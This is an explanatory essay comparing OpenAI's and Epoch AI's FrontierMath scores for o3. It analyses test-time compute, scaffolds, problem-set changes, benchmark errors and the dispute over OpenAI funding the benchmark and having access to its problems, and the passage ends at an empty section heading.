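# Epoch AI's 2025 FrontierMath test of OpenAI's o3

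## The benchmark and the two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, built it with money from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved just over 25% of the problems. No other model had then solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released a model called o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI published its own test of that model, which scored about 10%.

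The two scores did not quite measure the same thing, although people compared them because both were reported for o3 on FrontierMath. The December model (pre-release o3) never went on sale, and OpenAI confirmed that the model it did sell (released o3) was a different one, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. The set of problems had also grown in the meantime, and the two organisations ran their tests differently.

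### What FrontierMath is

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. Epoch AI had worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students. The problems cover number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry and category theory. Most would take a specialist hours, and some would take days.

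FrontierMath problems vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts 20% of the base set in Tier 1, at roughly undergraduate level, 40% in Tier 2, at graduate level, and 40% in Tier 3, at research level. A model could therefore, in principle, score 20% by solving only Tier 1 problems. "Research level" is a slightly generous label, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the top of this range as exploratory problems that would suit an advanced graduate student. The Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers both commented to Epoch AI on the difficulty, and Tao called the problems "extremely challenging", but they had seen only research-level problems. Tier 4, a separate set of 50 harder problems, dates from July 2025 and is not included in either o3 score.

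Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check, such as an integer, a matrix or an algebraic expression. A short script compares the model's answer with the known one, so hundreds of attempts can be graded with almost no effort and without anyone having to judge an argument. This format leaves out proofs. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former IMO silver medallist argues that contests with numerical answers reward rather different skills from contests with proofs, and that creative problems are surprisingly hard to write in the numerical format. That is a reason for caution in judging a model's ability as a mathematician from a score of 25% or 10%, but it doesn't explain why the two tests gave different scores.

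Models can also guess numerical answers. Epoch AI therefore asked for answers that were large numbers or complicated objects, and its reviewers checked that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. At that rate, blind guessing would yield fewer than three correct answers in 290. Shortcuts that involve more than blind guessing are harder to rule out, and one contributor wrote in a comment on the essay that some problems are much easier to guess than others.

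The other main design choice was to keep most of the problems private. Language models are trained on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and a model that was trained on a problem and its solution can score well from memory. To avoid this, FrontierMath uses "new and unpublished" problems (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI has released only ten of the 300 problems in the base set as samples, so outsiders have little basis for judging what solving a quarter of the benchmark involves.

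In its first FrontierMath tests, Epoch AI evaluated six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave them ample time to think and a Python environment to try out ideas. None solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models at the time scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older and easier sets of problems.

Besiroglu and colleagues reported errors in about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems from a random subsample that had gone through a second review. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting some problems and removing others, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores come from v1, the uncorrected version.

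### The announcement of 20 December 2024

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on the last of twelve days of product announcements. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, noticed from the event's title, "Early evals for OpenAI o3", that there would be no new model to try. Outside safety researchers could apply for access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company planned to launch the smaller o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after.

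The presentation was mostly benchmark results. Pre-release o3 scored 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. FrontierMath left much more room to show improvement. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, called it the toughest mathematical benchmark available and said that every model then on offer scored below 2%. According to the transcript on Coconote, he then said that "in aggressive test time settings we're able to get over 25%". Press reports later gave the phrase as "aggressive test-time compute settings", which is presumably what he meant.

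Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question, not to train. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer or attempt the same problem many times. Either can raise the score of an unchanged model. OpenAI (2025) wrote of o3 in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that "if we let it think longer, its performance keeps climbing". "Aggressive" settings use a lot of test-time compute, but Chen did not specify how much in his remark.

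When a model makes several attempts, the score depends on how the tester counts them. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and it can be much higher. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10% and k at 8, this comes to 57%. Pass@k overstates a model's ability because someone with the answer key has to pick out the successful attempt. A majority vote needs no key. The model works the problem many times, which takes a lot of computing, and submits only its most common answer. This method suits FrontierMath well because a program can immediately check whether two runs reached the same integer.

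OpenAI's chart had a bar at 25.2% for o3 beside one at 2.0% for the best earlier result. The o3 bar was in two shades of blue. Viewers estimated by eye that the dark part ended at 7% or 8%. The light part continued to 25.2%. OpenAI had therefore shown two scores for the same model, but it did not explain the shading at the event.

Readers have guessed at what the dark and light parts of the December chart meant. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took the dark part for a low-compute mode with six tries per problem and the light part for a high-compute mode that used the best of a thousand. Those counts seem to come from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles featured in the same livestream, which had involved runs with 6 and 1,024 samples. There is no sign that OpenAI used the same numbers for FrontierMath. Others concluded that o3 had submitted a single answer to each problem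 even for the higher score, which would rule out pass@k but would fit a majority vote. Six weeks later, *OpenAI o3-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) used shaded regions on its AIME chart to show the result of a majority vote over 64 samples, but that chart was for a different test and does not establish what the shading meant in December.

The rise from 2.0% to 25.2% is a factor of more than twelve. But if, as some readers supposed, the lower score in the dark part shows o3 under roughly the conditions in which earlier models had scored 2%, the improvement was a factor of about four. That would still have been a large jump for one model.

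Little of this reached the public. Fortune wrote in January that o3 had scored "a shade over 25%" and gave no second figure. In a thread quoted in *o3 oh my*, an OpenAI researcher likewise wrote that o3 had raised the state of the art from 2% to 25%. The researcher also named the problem set, "FrontierMath 2024-11-26", a version with 180 problems.

### Epoch AI's test of 18 April 2025

The base set had grown to 300 problems by the time OpenAI released o3. Ten of these are public, and Epoch AI tests models only on the other 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the procedure in some detail and, despite its title, also covers the base set.

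The model receives one problem at a time, with a prompt that sets out the rules. It may write out its reasoning until its budget runs out, and it may write and run Python code using libraries for algebra and number theory. Each run can last at most 30 seconds, and nothing carries over to the next. The prompt includes advice to start with a high-level plan and to check the answer against the problem's conditions before submitting.

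The model submits a Python function named answer(), which takes no input and returns the solution. The function has 30 seconds to run on ordinary hardware. This lets a model give an answer too large or intricate to type out, if it can write code to construct it. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a failure to submit earns none.

A model's scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code that surround it. The same model can get different scores in different scaffolds, because one scaffold may give it better tools or more chances to catch its own mistakes. OpenAI used its own scaffold in December, and Epoch AI had no part in running that evaluation.

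Epoch AI also sets a token budget for each problem, which covers everything the model reads and writes. Tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text. A model that uses about two thirds of the budget without answering has to submit in its next message, and one that hits the limit scores nothing on that problem. Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold, to the documented 1,000,000 tokens, on 13 November 2025, after it saw models hitting the limit more and more often. Assuming it made no other change between April and November, o3's limit in April 2025 was 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words of English text.

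Under these conditions, the released o3 solved about 29 of the 290 problems, or about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that it came third among OpenAI's models, behind o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%, and o3-mini. OpenAI had released o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on the same day as o3. Scientific American later put o4-mini's score at around 20%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that Epoch AI had earlier measured o3-mini at 11%.

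| Tester | Model | Problems | Score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, higher figure | pre-release o3 | 180 | 25.2% | 3.2 |
| OpenAI, lower figure | pre-release o3 | 180 | 7–8%, by eye | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | released o3 | 290 | about 10% | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI | o4-mini | 290 | 15–19% | 2.1–2.3 |
| Epoch AI | o3-mini | 290 | 11% | 1.8 |

The last column follows from the scores and the numbers of problems by the usual formula for a proportion.

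### Whether chance could account for the gap

Any score on a few hundred problems carries some luck. A model may solve a problem on Tuesday and miss it on Wednesday, and a different selection of equally hard problems would have given a slightly different total. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck. For a model that solves a share p of n problems it is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For released o3, with p = 0.10 and n = 290, the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. This agrees with the margin of plus or minus 2 points that Epoch AI reports for a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that also scored 10% on the same 290 problems. For OpenAI's higher figure, with p = 0.252 and n = 180, the standard error is 3.2 points.

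The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(1.8² + 3.2²), or about 3.7 points. The difference of 15.2 points is roughly four standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in ten thousand comparisons. So the two tests measured different things, or the same thing under different conditions.

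The calculation is approximate, partly because the two scores are not independent. OpenAI's 180 problems came from an earlier version of the same benchmark, so the two sets overlap. The overlap cancels out some of the random variation in which problems were chosen. This would make the true standard error of the difference smaller than 3.7 and the evidence that the gap is not due to chance a little stronger. If the problems that only Epoch AI used were harder on average, they would explain part of the gap, but as a real difference between the tests rather than luck.

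The 25.2% score cannot come from a single run on 180 problems, because 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI must have averaged over several runs or scored a slightly different number of problems. Averaging would shrink the standard error somewhat, and dropping a few problems would barely change it, so the conclusion holds either way.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to read much into Epoch AI's ranking of the smaller models. One percentage point separates o3-mini from o3, about three problems out of 290, which is well within the noise. The lead of o4-mini over o3 is larger, nearly two standard errors at the bottom of o4-mini's range and about three at the top.

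### What OpenAI published in April, and the press

When OpenAI released o3, it published a launch page and a long safety document, OpenAI (2025), *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The text of neither mentions FrontierMath, though the launch page does discuss other mathematics tests. For the 2025 AIME, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 98.4% pass@1 and 100% by majority vote over eight attempts. It said that the model could use Python and warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools. Similar details on the December chart would have left readers with much less to guess. The best-known FrontierMath score for any model called o3 was still the 25%, which came from a model that was not available to buy.

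Much of the press saw Epoch AI's result as reflecting badly on OpenAI. Crouse's article of 22 April ran under a headline about a discrepancy that "reveals gaps in performance claims", and Crouse opened by saying that o3 had done worse than OpenAI originally stated. Further down, Crouse was milder, noting that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December and advising readers to check version numbers before giving up on benchmarks altogether. Crouse gave only the 25% as OpenAI's December result.

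Dataconomy reported that o3 had scored below what OpenAI "initially implied", but it also noted, citing Epoch AI, that the company's own published results had included a lower-bound score in line with the 10%. The numbers support this. If the dark part of the December bar stood at 8% of 180 problems, it was less than one combined standard error from 10% of 290, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable. They come from different models in different scaffolds, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Still, anyone who had taken the dark part of the bar as the guide to ordinary use would have had little reason to be surprised in April.

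## Why the scores differed

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's December test, so it could only guess why the scores differed. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute or a different set of problems. OpenAI staff and ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, pointed out that the released o3 was not the model tested in December. All of these factors may have contributed, but some could explain much more of the 15-point gap than others.

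### The set of problems

If the problems Epoch AI added between the two tests were harder, the same model would score lower on Epoch AI's 290 problems than on OpenAI's 180, but only by a limited amount.

A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 solved. Suppose that all 180 stayed in the set, and that the model solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones. Its score would be

45 / 290 = 15.5%

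In the worst case, the ten problems that Epoch AI published as samples all came from the 45 that o3 had solved:

35 / 290 = 12.1%

If o3 had failed all 120 new problems, its score would still be above 10%, though only by a little more than the standard error of Epoch AI's score. Failing them all is also very unlikely, since a model with just a 5% chance of solving each one would do so about once in 500 tries. Under the milder assumption that o3 would do half as well on the new problems as on the old ones, it would score about 20%, which would explain 5 of the 15 points.

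The arithmetic assumes that Epoch AI kept the old problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems to form the core of the benchmark. This suggests that the 180 were a first instalment and that Epoch AI then added the rest, but it doesn't prove that all 180 stayed in the set. Even if o3 failed every new problem, Epoch AI would have had to remove 16 of the 45 problems o3 had solved earlier to bring its total down to the 29 it solved in April. If Epoch AI removed problems regardless of whether o3 had solved them, it would have had to remove about 64 of the 180.

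### The version of the model

ARC Prize tested both the pre-release and released versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The pre-release version scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute. The released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025).

The "low compute" setting in December was different from the "low effort" setting in April, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that the test-time compute of pre-release o3 is not available in the released model. At high effort, released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier.

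OpenAI said that it had trained pre-release o3 on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI. Some of the drop in ARC scores may therefore come from less training on the puzzles. The scores are good evidence that the two versions performed very differently as OpenAI ran and sold them, but they don't show how many points the change of model lowered the FrontierMath score by.

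Candid.Technology reported in *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said OpenAI had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use. Zhou said this made the model "more cost efficient" and more useful in general, and that its results might differ from the December demonstration. Zhou had an interest in defending the company, but was fairly frank in conceding that OpenAI had demonstrated one model and then sold another that was cheaper to run.

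In August 2025, OpenAI published its own FrontierMath score for the released o3. The benchmark table in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists o3 at 15.8%, at high effort and with only a Python tool. That score is 9.4 points below the December figure. This difference makes up more than half of the gap, and Epoch AI's methods did not cause it.

The model may not account for all of the 9.4-point difference. The December score came from "aggressive" test-time settings, while high effort is an ordinary option for customers. OpenAI did not state in the table how many problems it had used, so the problem set may also have changed.

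### Test-time compute and scaffold

OpenAI and Epoch AI had already got very different results for o3-mini. When OpenAI launched o3-mini in early 2025, it reported that the model, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI measured 11% at the same effort setting. This 21-point gap is wider than the one for o3.

Access to Python doesn't explain the difference, because Epoch AI also gives models a Python tool. Pass@k doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI counted first attempts. OpenAI used the older set of 180 problems, but 32% of 180 is about 58 problems, which would still be 20% of 290 if Epoch AI kept them all. The difference therefore comes mostly from how OpenAI ran the model, unless it tested a stronger internal version of o3-mini than the one it sold.

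Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run, the text o3-mini produced while working on the problems. Glazer described them as extremely long. In them the model carried on a kind of internal dialogue and was fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking until it reached a solution it was confident in. Glazer did not know exactly how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, but listed extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possibilities. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get such performance from the model.

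The results by difficulty fit this account. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems, only slightly below its overall rate. Epoch AI, testing o3-mini at medium effort, found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers. Longer reasoning would plausibly help most on hard problems, where a model has more chances to make mistakes and benefits more from catching them. OpenAI's Tier 3 result is another reason to doubt that the problem set explains much of the difference in scores. If Tier 3 problems were only slightly harder than average for a model in OpenAI's setup, adding more of them would not have lowered o3's score much.

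OpenAI's own figures are hard to reconcile unless the test conditions differed greatly. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini early in the year and 15.8% for o3, the larger and later model, in August. Both scores were for high effort with a Python tool. o3-mini is unlikely to have been twice as good as o3 at these problems, and the new problems alone could not have lowered o3-mini's score below about 20%. Most likely, the August table shows roughly what a customer could get, and the earlier scores came from much longer reasoning.

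It is difficult to say how much of the difference came from compute and how much from the scaffold, partly because a scaffold can use extra compute, as a majority vote does. Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. If the limit in April was 100,000 tokens per problem, o3 had little room for the kind of trace that Glazer described.

### Epoch AI's higher score for released o3

In a 2026 review of forecasts about AI progress, Epoch AI gave about 18.7% as its highest score for the released o3, compared with the 10% it reported in April 2025. It did not identify the run or settings behind the higher score. Epoch AI also said its scores are often somewhat lower than OpenAI's.

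Epoch AI attributes the 18.7% score to o3, and the figure is plausible for that model. It differs from OpenAI's 15.8% by less than one standard error of the difference. One might still suspect a mix-up with o4-mini, because Crouse reported that o4-mini had scored between 15% and 19% in April. No whole number of problems out of 290 gives 18.7%, but 54 out of 289 does, which would fit a single run in which one problem went unscored. Epoch AI's rules allow a few unscored problems.

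Reasoning effort could explain why this score is so much higher than the one from April. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, lists o3 separately at low, medium and high effort. The highest score probably comes from the high-effort run, and the 10% may come from a lower-effort run. The larger token budget of November 2025 could also explain the difference. Epoch AI reran some recent, high-performing models with it, and o3 may or may not have been among them.

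| Tester | Model | Conditions | Score on v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | pre-release o3 | "aggressive" test-time compute | 25.2% |
| Epoch AI, April 2025 | released o3 | Epoch AI's scaffold | about 10% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | released o3 | high effort, Python tool | 15.8% |
| Epoch AI, cited in 2026 | released o3 | highest score, settings not given | about 18.7% |

If the 18.7% is right, Epoch AI got two scores almost 9 points apart for the same model. That difference is more than half of the original gap and about three standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The remaining 6.5 points between 18.7% and OpenAI's 25.2% are only 1.6 standard errors. A somewhat harder problem set could account for most of that, even without a better model or more compute in December.

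### The errors in the problems

All of these scores come from v1, which had errors in many of its problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A full human review followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, as of 12 June, the review had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1-3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, 147 of 350 problems (42%) were corrected or removed, about eight times the error rate that Epoch AI had estimated from a sample in 2024.

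Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A small error can spoil a problem when a program checks only the final answer. One public sample problem had a mistake in its statement, and Epoch AI noticed in January 2026 that several models had been correctly answering the problem as written, presumably without receiving credit.

Both o3 scores therefore probably understate the share of sound problems that each model could solve. The audit changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1-3. If no model could earn a point on any of those, the highest possible score on v1 was about 57%. If errors were also spread evenly, 25.2% would correspond to about 44% of the sound problems and 10% to about 17%. The first assumption is extreme, since a model could sometimes have matched the expected answer despite an error, so these figures give only a rough idea of the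 scale.

The errors can't explain why the two scores differed. Even if they were concentrated in the problems that Epoch AI added after November 2024, at most they could make o3 fail every new problem, and the floor of 12% to 15.5% already allows for that.

All models scored higher on v2, but their ranking stayed similar. So v1 had worked reasonably well for comparing models that Epoch AI tested in the same way. It was much less reliable for supporting absolute claims, such as OpenAI's claim that o3 had solved a quarter of the benchmark.

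Released o3 appears to have scored 33% on v2. Epoch AI's *o3* page lists the score first among its mathematics results, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page lists the corresponding result, 55%, directly before the one for Tier 4 (v2). The 33% score does not show that the released model had caught up with the 25.2% of December 2024, because Epoch AI had since corrected the problems and raised the token limit, and it could not run the same test on pre-release o3.

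The v2 score offers a rough check on the April result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 10% on v1, and it appears to have scored 25% on v2. If 10% had been a fair measure of the released o3, o3 would probably have scored about 25% on v2 too. It scored 8 points higher, a difference of about two standard errors, which is modest evidence that the April test understated o3's ability.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

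Questions about test conditions came up again when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared successive versions of the launch page. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) stayed at 97.6%. The score for Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the initial drop amounts to four problems. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run.

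A cybersecurity test on the same page is closer to what happened with o3. OpenAI raised the score of its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on that test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was looking into restoring the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

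## Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owned the problems, and had most of the solutions when it announced that o3 had solved a quarter of them. Few people outside OpenAI and Epoch AI knew this at the time. When it became public in January 2025, it raised the concern that o3 might have done well because OpenAI had already seen the problems. This concern is separate from questions about compute or model versions.

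### How the funding became public

Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI in the November 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath, or in the next three revisions. On 20 December, hours before the o3 livestream, it posted a fifth version with a note thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts. Epoch AI did not say in the note that the support was money, or that OpenAI could see the problems.

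In mid-January a contractor for Epoch AI, writing as "meemi" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, said that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that many of the mathematicians did not know this. meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply and confirmed both the funding and the access.

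Epoch AI set out the terms around 23 January. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see every problem statement and all the solutions except those for a held-out set of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch AI asked for this before FrontierMath launched in November, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, six weeks after the launch. The delay may have had an ordinary explanation, but in the meantime the public took FrontierMath for an independent test.

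The price paid for FrontierMath is not public. Epoch AI's *Funders* page gives amounts for most donations but none for commissioned work. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for an earlier pilot.

### Where Epoch AI's accounts differ

Within about a week, Besiroglu, Glazer and the official clarification gave three rather different descriptions of the arrangement.

| | Besiroglu's reply | Glazer's comments | Epoch AI's clarification |
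|---|---|---|---|
| Telling contributors | The contract ruled out disclosing the funder | – | Epoch AI could have said that an AI company was the sponsor |
| State of the held-out set | Already exists | In development | Nearly finished |
| What OpenAI sees of it | Nothing | Nothing before the test | The statements, but not the solutions |

The two accounts of the contract can both be true, because Epoch AI could not name OpenAI but could say that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu hinted at this in his reply when he mentioned that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an unnamed lab. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, took the apology to mean that Epoch AI had been unable to disclose the funding, and other readers probably did too. The clarification removed most of that excuse for Epoch AI's silence.

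Besiroglu wrote that the held-out set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". Glazer then pointed out that the set did not exist yet, so nobody could have used it to check the 25% score. A user called bruce added this correction to a running summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Besiroglu had also said that OpenAI had not seen the set, which turned out to be true only of the solutions.

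### What the contributors knew

Epoch AI had the mathematicians who wrote the problems sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them up in shared online editors. According to meemi's post, most of them assumed the problems were staying inside Epoch AI, a natural assumption given those rules. Epoch AI did not write to them about OpenAI on 20 December.

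*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argues that a number of contributors cared about AI safety and would not have wanted to help a leading AI developer build better models. However, one contributor commented there that it had been clear from "reading between the lines" that there was an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This mathematician drafted an email to withdraw, never sent it, and later felt that staying had been right. meemi raised the smaller point that many people will work for less at a nonprofit than on a project for OpenAI.

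Epoch AI conceded almost all of this. Besiroglu wrote that the mathematicians deserved to know who might see their work, and that Epoch AI should have made openness with them a condition of the deal. The complaint was justified, but it has no direct bearing on whether o3 earned its score. It mainly gave people less reason to trust what either organisation said about that.

### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

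Besiroglu answered that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training. This reassured few people, and several asked why Epoch AI had not got the promise in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders could not check it and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. As of 21 January, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about the agreement.

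Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, answered a few days later in posts on Twitter, which bruce copied into the summary on 24 January. McAleese wrote that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath data, on anything derived from it, or on data aimed at it. McAleese's reasons for being sure were that OpenAI had downloaded the benchmark long after it froze the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after it picked the version of the model to announce.

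The dates fit this account. The 180-problem set OpenAI used is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the livestream. This is not proof, because OpenAI could have received earlier batches, and McAleese was defending OpenAI as an employee. But the statement is specific, and colleagues at OpenAI would have known if it was false.

Glazer said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself on problems OpenAI had not seen, but personally thought the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. The economist Paul Romer found this naive in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. In Romer's view, a company racing to dominate a market can profit from a lie that holds up only briefly, because its customers have no alternative by the time the truth comes out.

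Romer also thought the held-out set was close to worthless, arguing that if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay mathematicians to solve them too, because it has the statements. Romer was right that OpenAI could do this. Withholding only the solutions protects well against accidental training on them but poorly against deliberate cheating. However, Romer had no evidence that OpenAI had cheated, and was too pessimistic in predicting that Epoch AI would never get to assess o3 independently. Epoch AI did so in April, although it tested the released model.

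### Whether the problems guided development

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Its researchers can try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, a practice known as hill climbing. For this they need problems that their models sometimes fail, and by late 2024 the older mathematics sets were too easy to be much use. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a second model that graded each step of o3's reasoning, and that FrontierMath would have been a good way to check those grades. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this, but notes that a promise not to train on the problems would still allow it.

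One commenter there doubted that the advantage was worth much, since OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose or spend a little more time hiring mathematicians. That is probably true for a company as rich as OpenAI, but it had already hired mathematicians through Epoch AI and presumably thought the result was worth the money. Its competitors could not run the benchmark in-house.

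McAleese denied this use as well, writing that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". If OpenAI saw the results only after it had chosen the final version, it could not have used them to guide development, and meemi accepted that the earlier rumour was wrong if McAleese's account was true. The denial covered only those two models. OpenAI kept its copy of the problems, and Besiroglu had described the verbal agreement as banning only training.

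### Whether access explains the 25%

If o3 had memorised solutions, it should have been able to reproduce them with little compute. Yet the lower part of OpenAI's December bar stood at only 7% or 8%. If that was the same model with less test-time compute, as seems likely, then most of the score depended on long computation. Memorisation also seems unlikely to explain o3-mini's score in OpenAI's test, since it would have raised the model's score in Epoch AI's test too.

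The difficulty of the solved problems is also informative. In December 2024 Glazer said that of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* inferred from another of Glazer's posts that this included o3. The post puts the make-up of the benchmark at the time at 25%, 50% and 25%. Applied to the roughly 45 problems that o3 solved out of 180, these shares give

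Tier 1: 18 / 45 = 40%
Tier 2: 22.5 / 90 = 25%
Tier 3: 4.5 / 45 = 10%

A model's score should fall on the harder tiers if it is working the problems out, but there is little reason for it to fall if the model is recalling answers. OpenAI's result for o3-mini is less reassuring because the model scored about as well on Tier 3 as it did overall, which could be a sign of memorised answers. But Glazer saw long, self-correcting reasoning in that run, which does not look like recall.

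Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the 25%, but indirect help is harder to rule out. If OpenAI had trained o3 on similar problems or tuned its methods against FrontierMath, the gains could well have appeared mainly in long runs. The evidence that OpenAI did neither is largely McAleese's word.

The held-out set was meant to settle whether OpenAI's access to the other problems had raised o3's score. Epoch AI's April test of the released o3 covered all 290 private problems, including those with held-out solutions, but Epoch AI does not appear to have published a separate score for them. No held-out score for pre-release o3 appears to be public either. Testing pre-release o3 on the held-out set would have been worthwhile, because a true success rate of 10% on unfamiliar problems would have meant solving about 5 of 50, nearly three standard errors below OpenAI's 25.2%.

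### Later models on the held-out problems

For later OpenAI models, Epoch AI did publish separate results for the problems OpenAI had not seen. It withheld more of Tier 4 than it had of earlier problems. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one by hand in the ChatGPT web app and one in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, five of which OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same breakdown for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* extends the breakdown to the base set.

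| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1-3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If access had no effect and both parts of Tier 4 were equally hard, three or four of GPT-5 Pro's eight solutions would have been in the held-out part. Five were, which is slightly more, so there is no sign that access helped. Most likely the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier, which would also explain why the next two models did better on them. The result for Tiers 1-3 goes the other way, with a higher score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

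Testing a competitor's model on the same two parts would show how much the parts differ in difficulty, because the competitor has seen neither. Without that baseline, the Tier 4 figures can't rule out a modest benefit from access. They do show that OpenAI's models can solve very hard problems that the company has never seen. But they are only weak evidence that o3's score was real, because Tier 4 did not exist in December 2024 and the models tested on it are newer and much stronger than o3.

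### What Epoch AI changed

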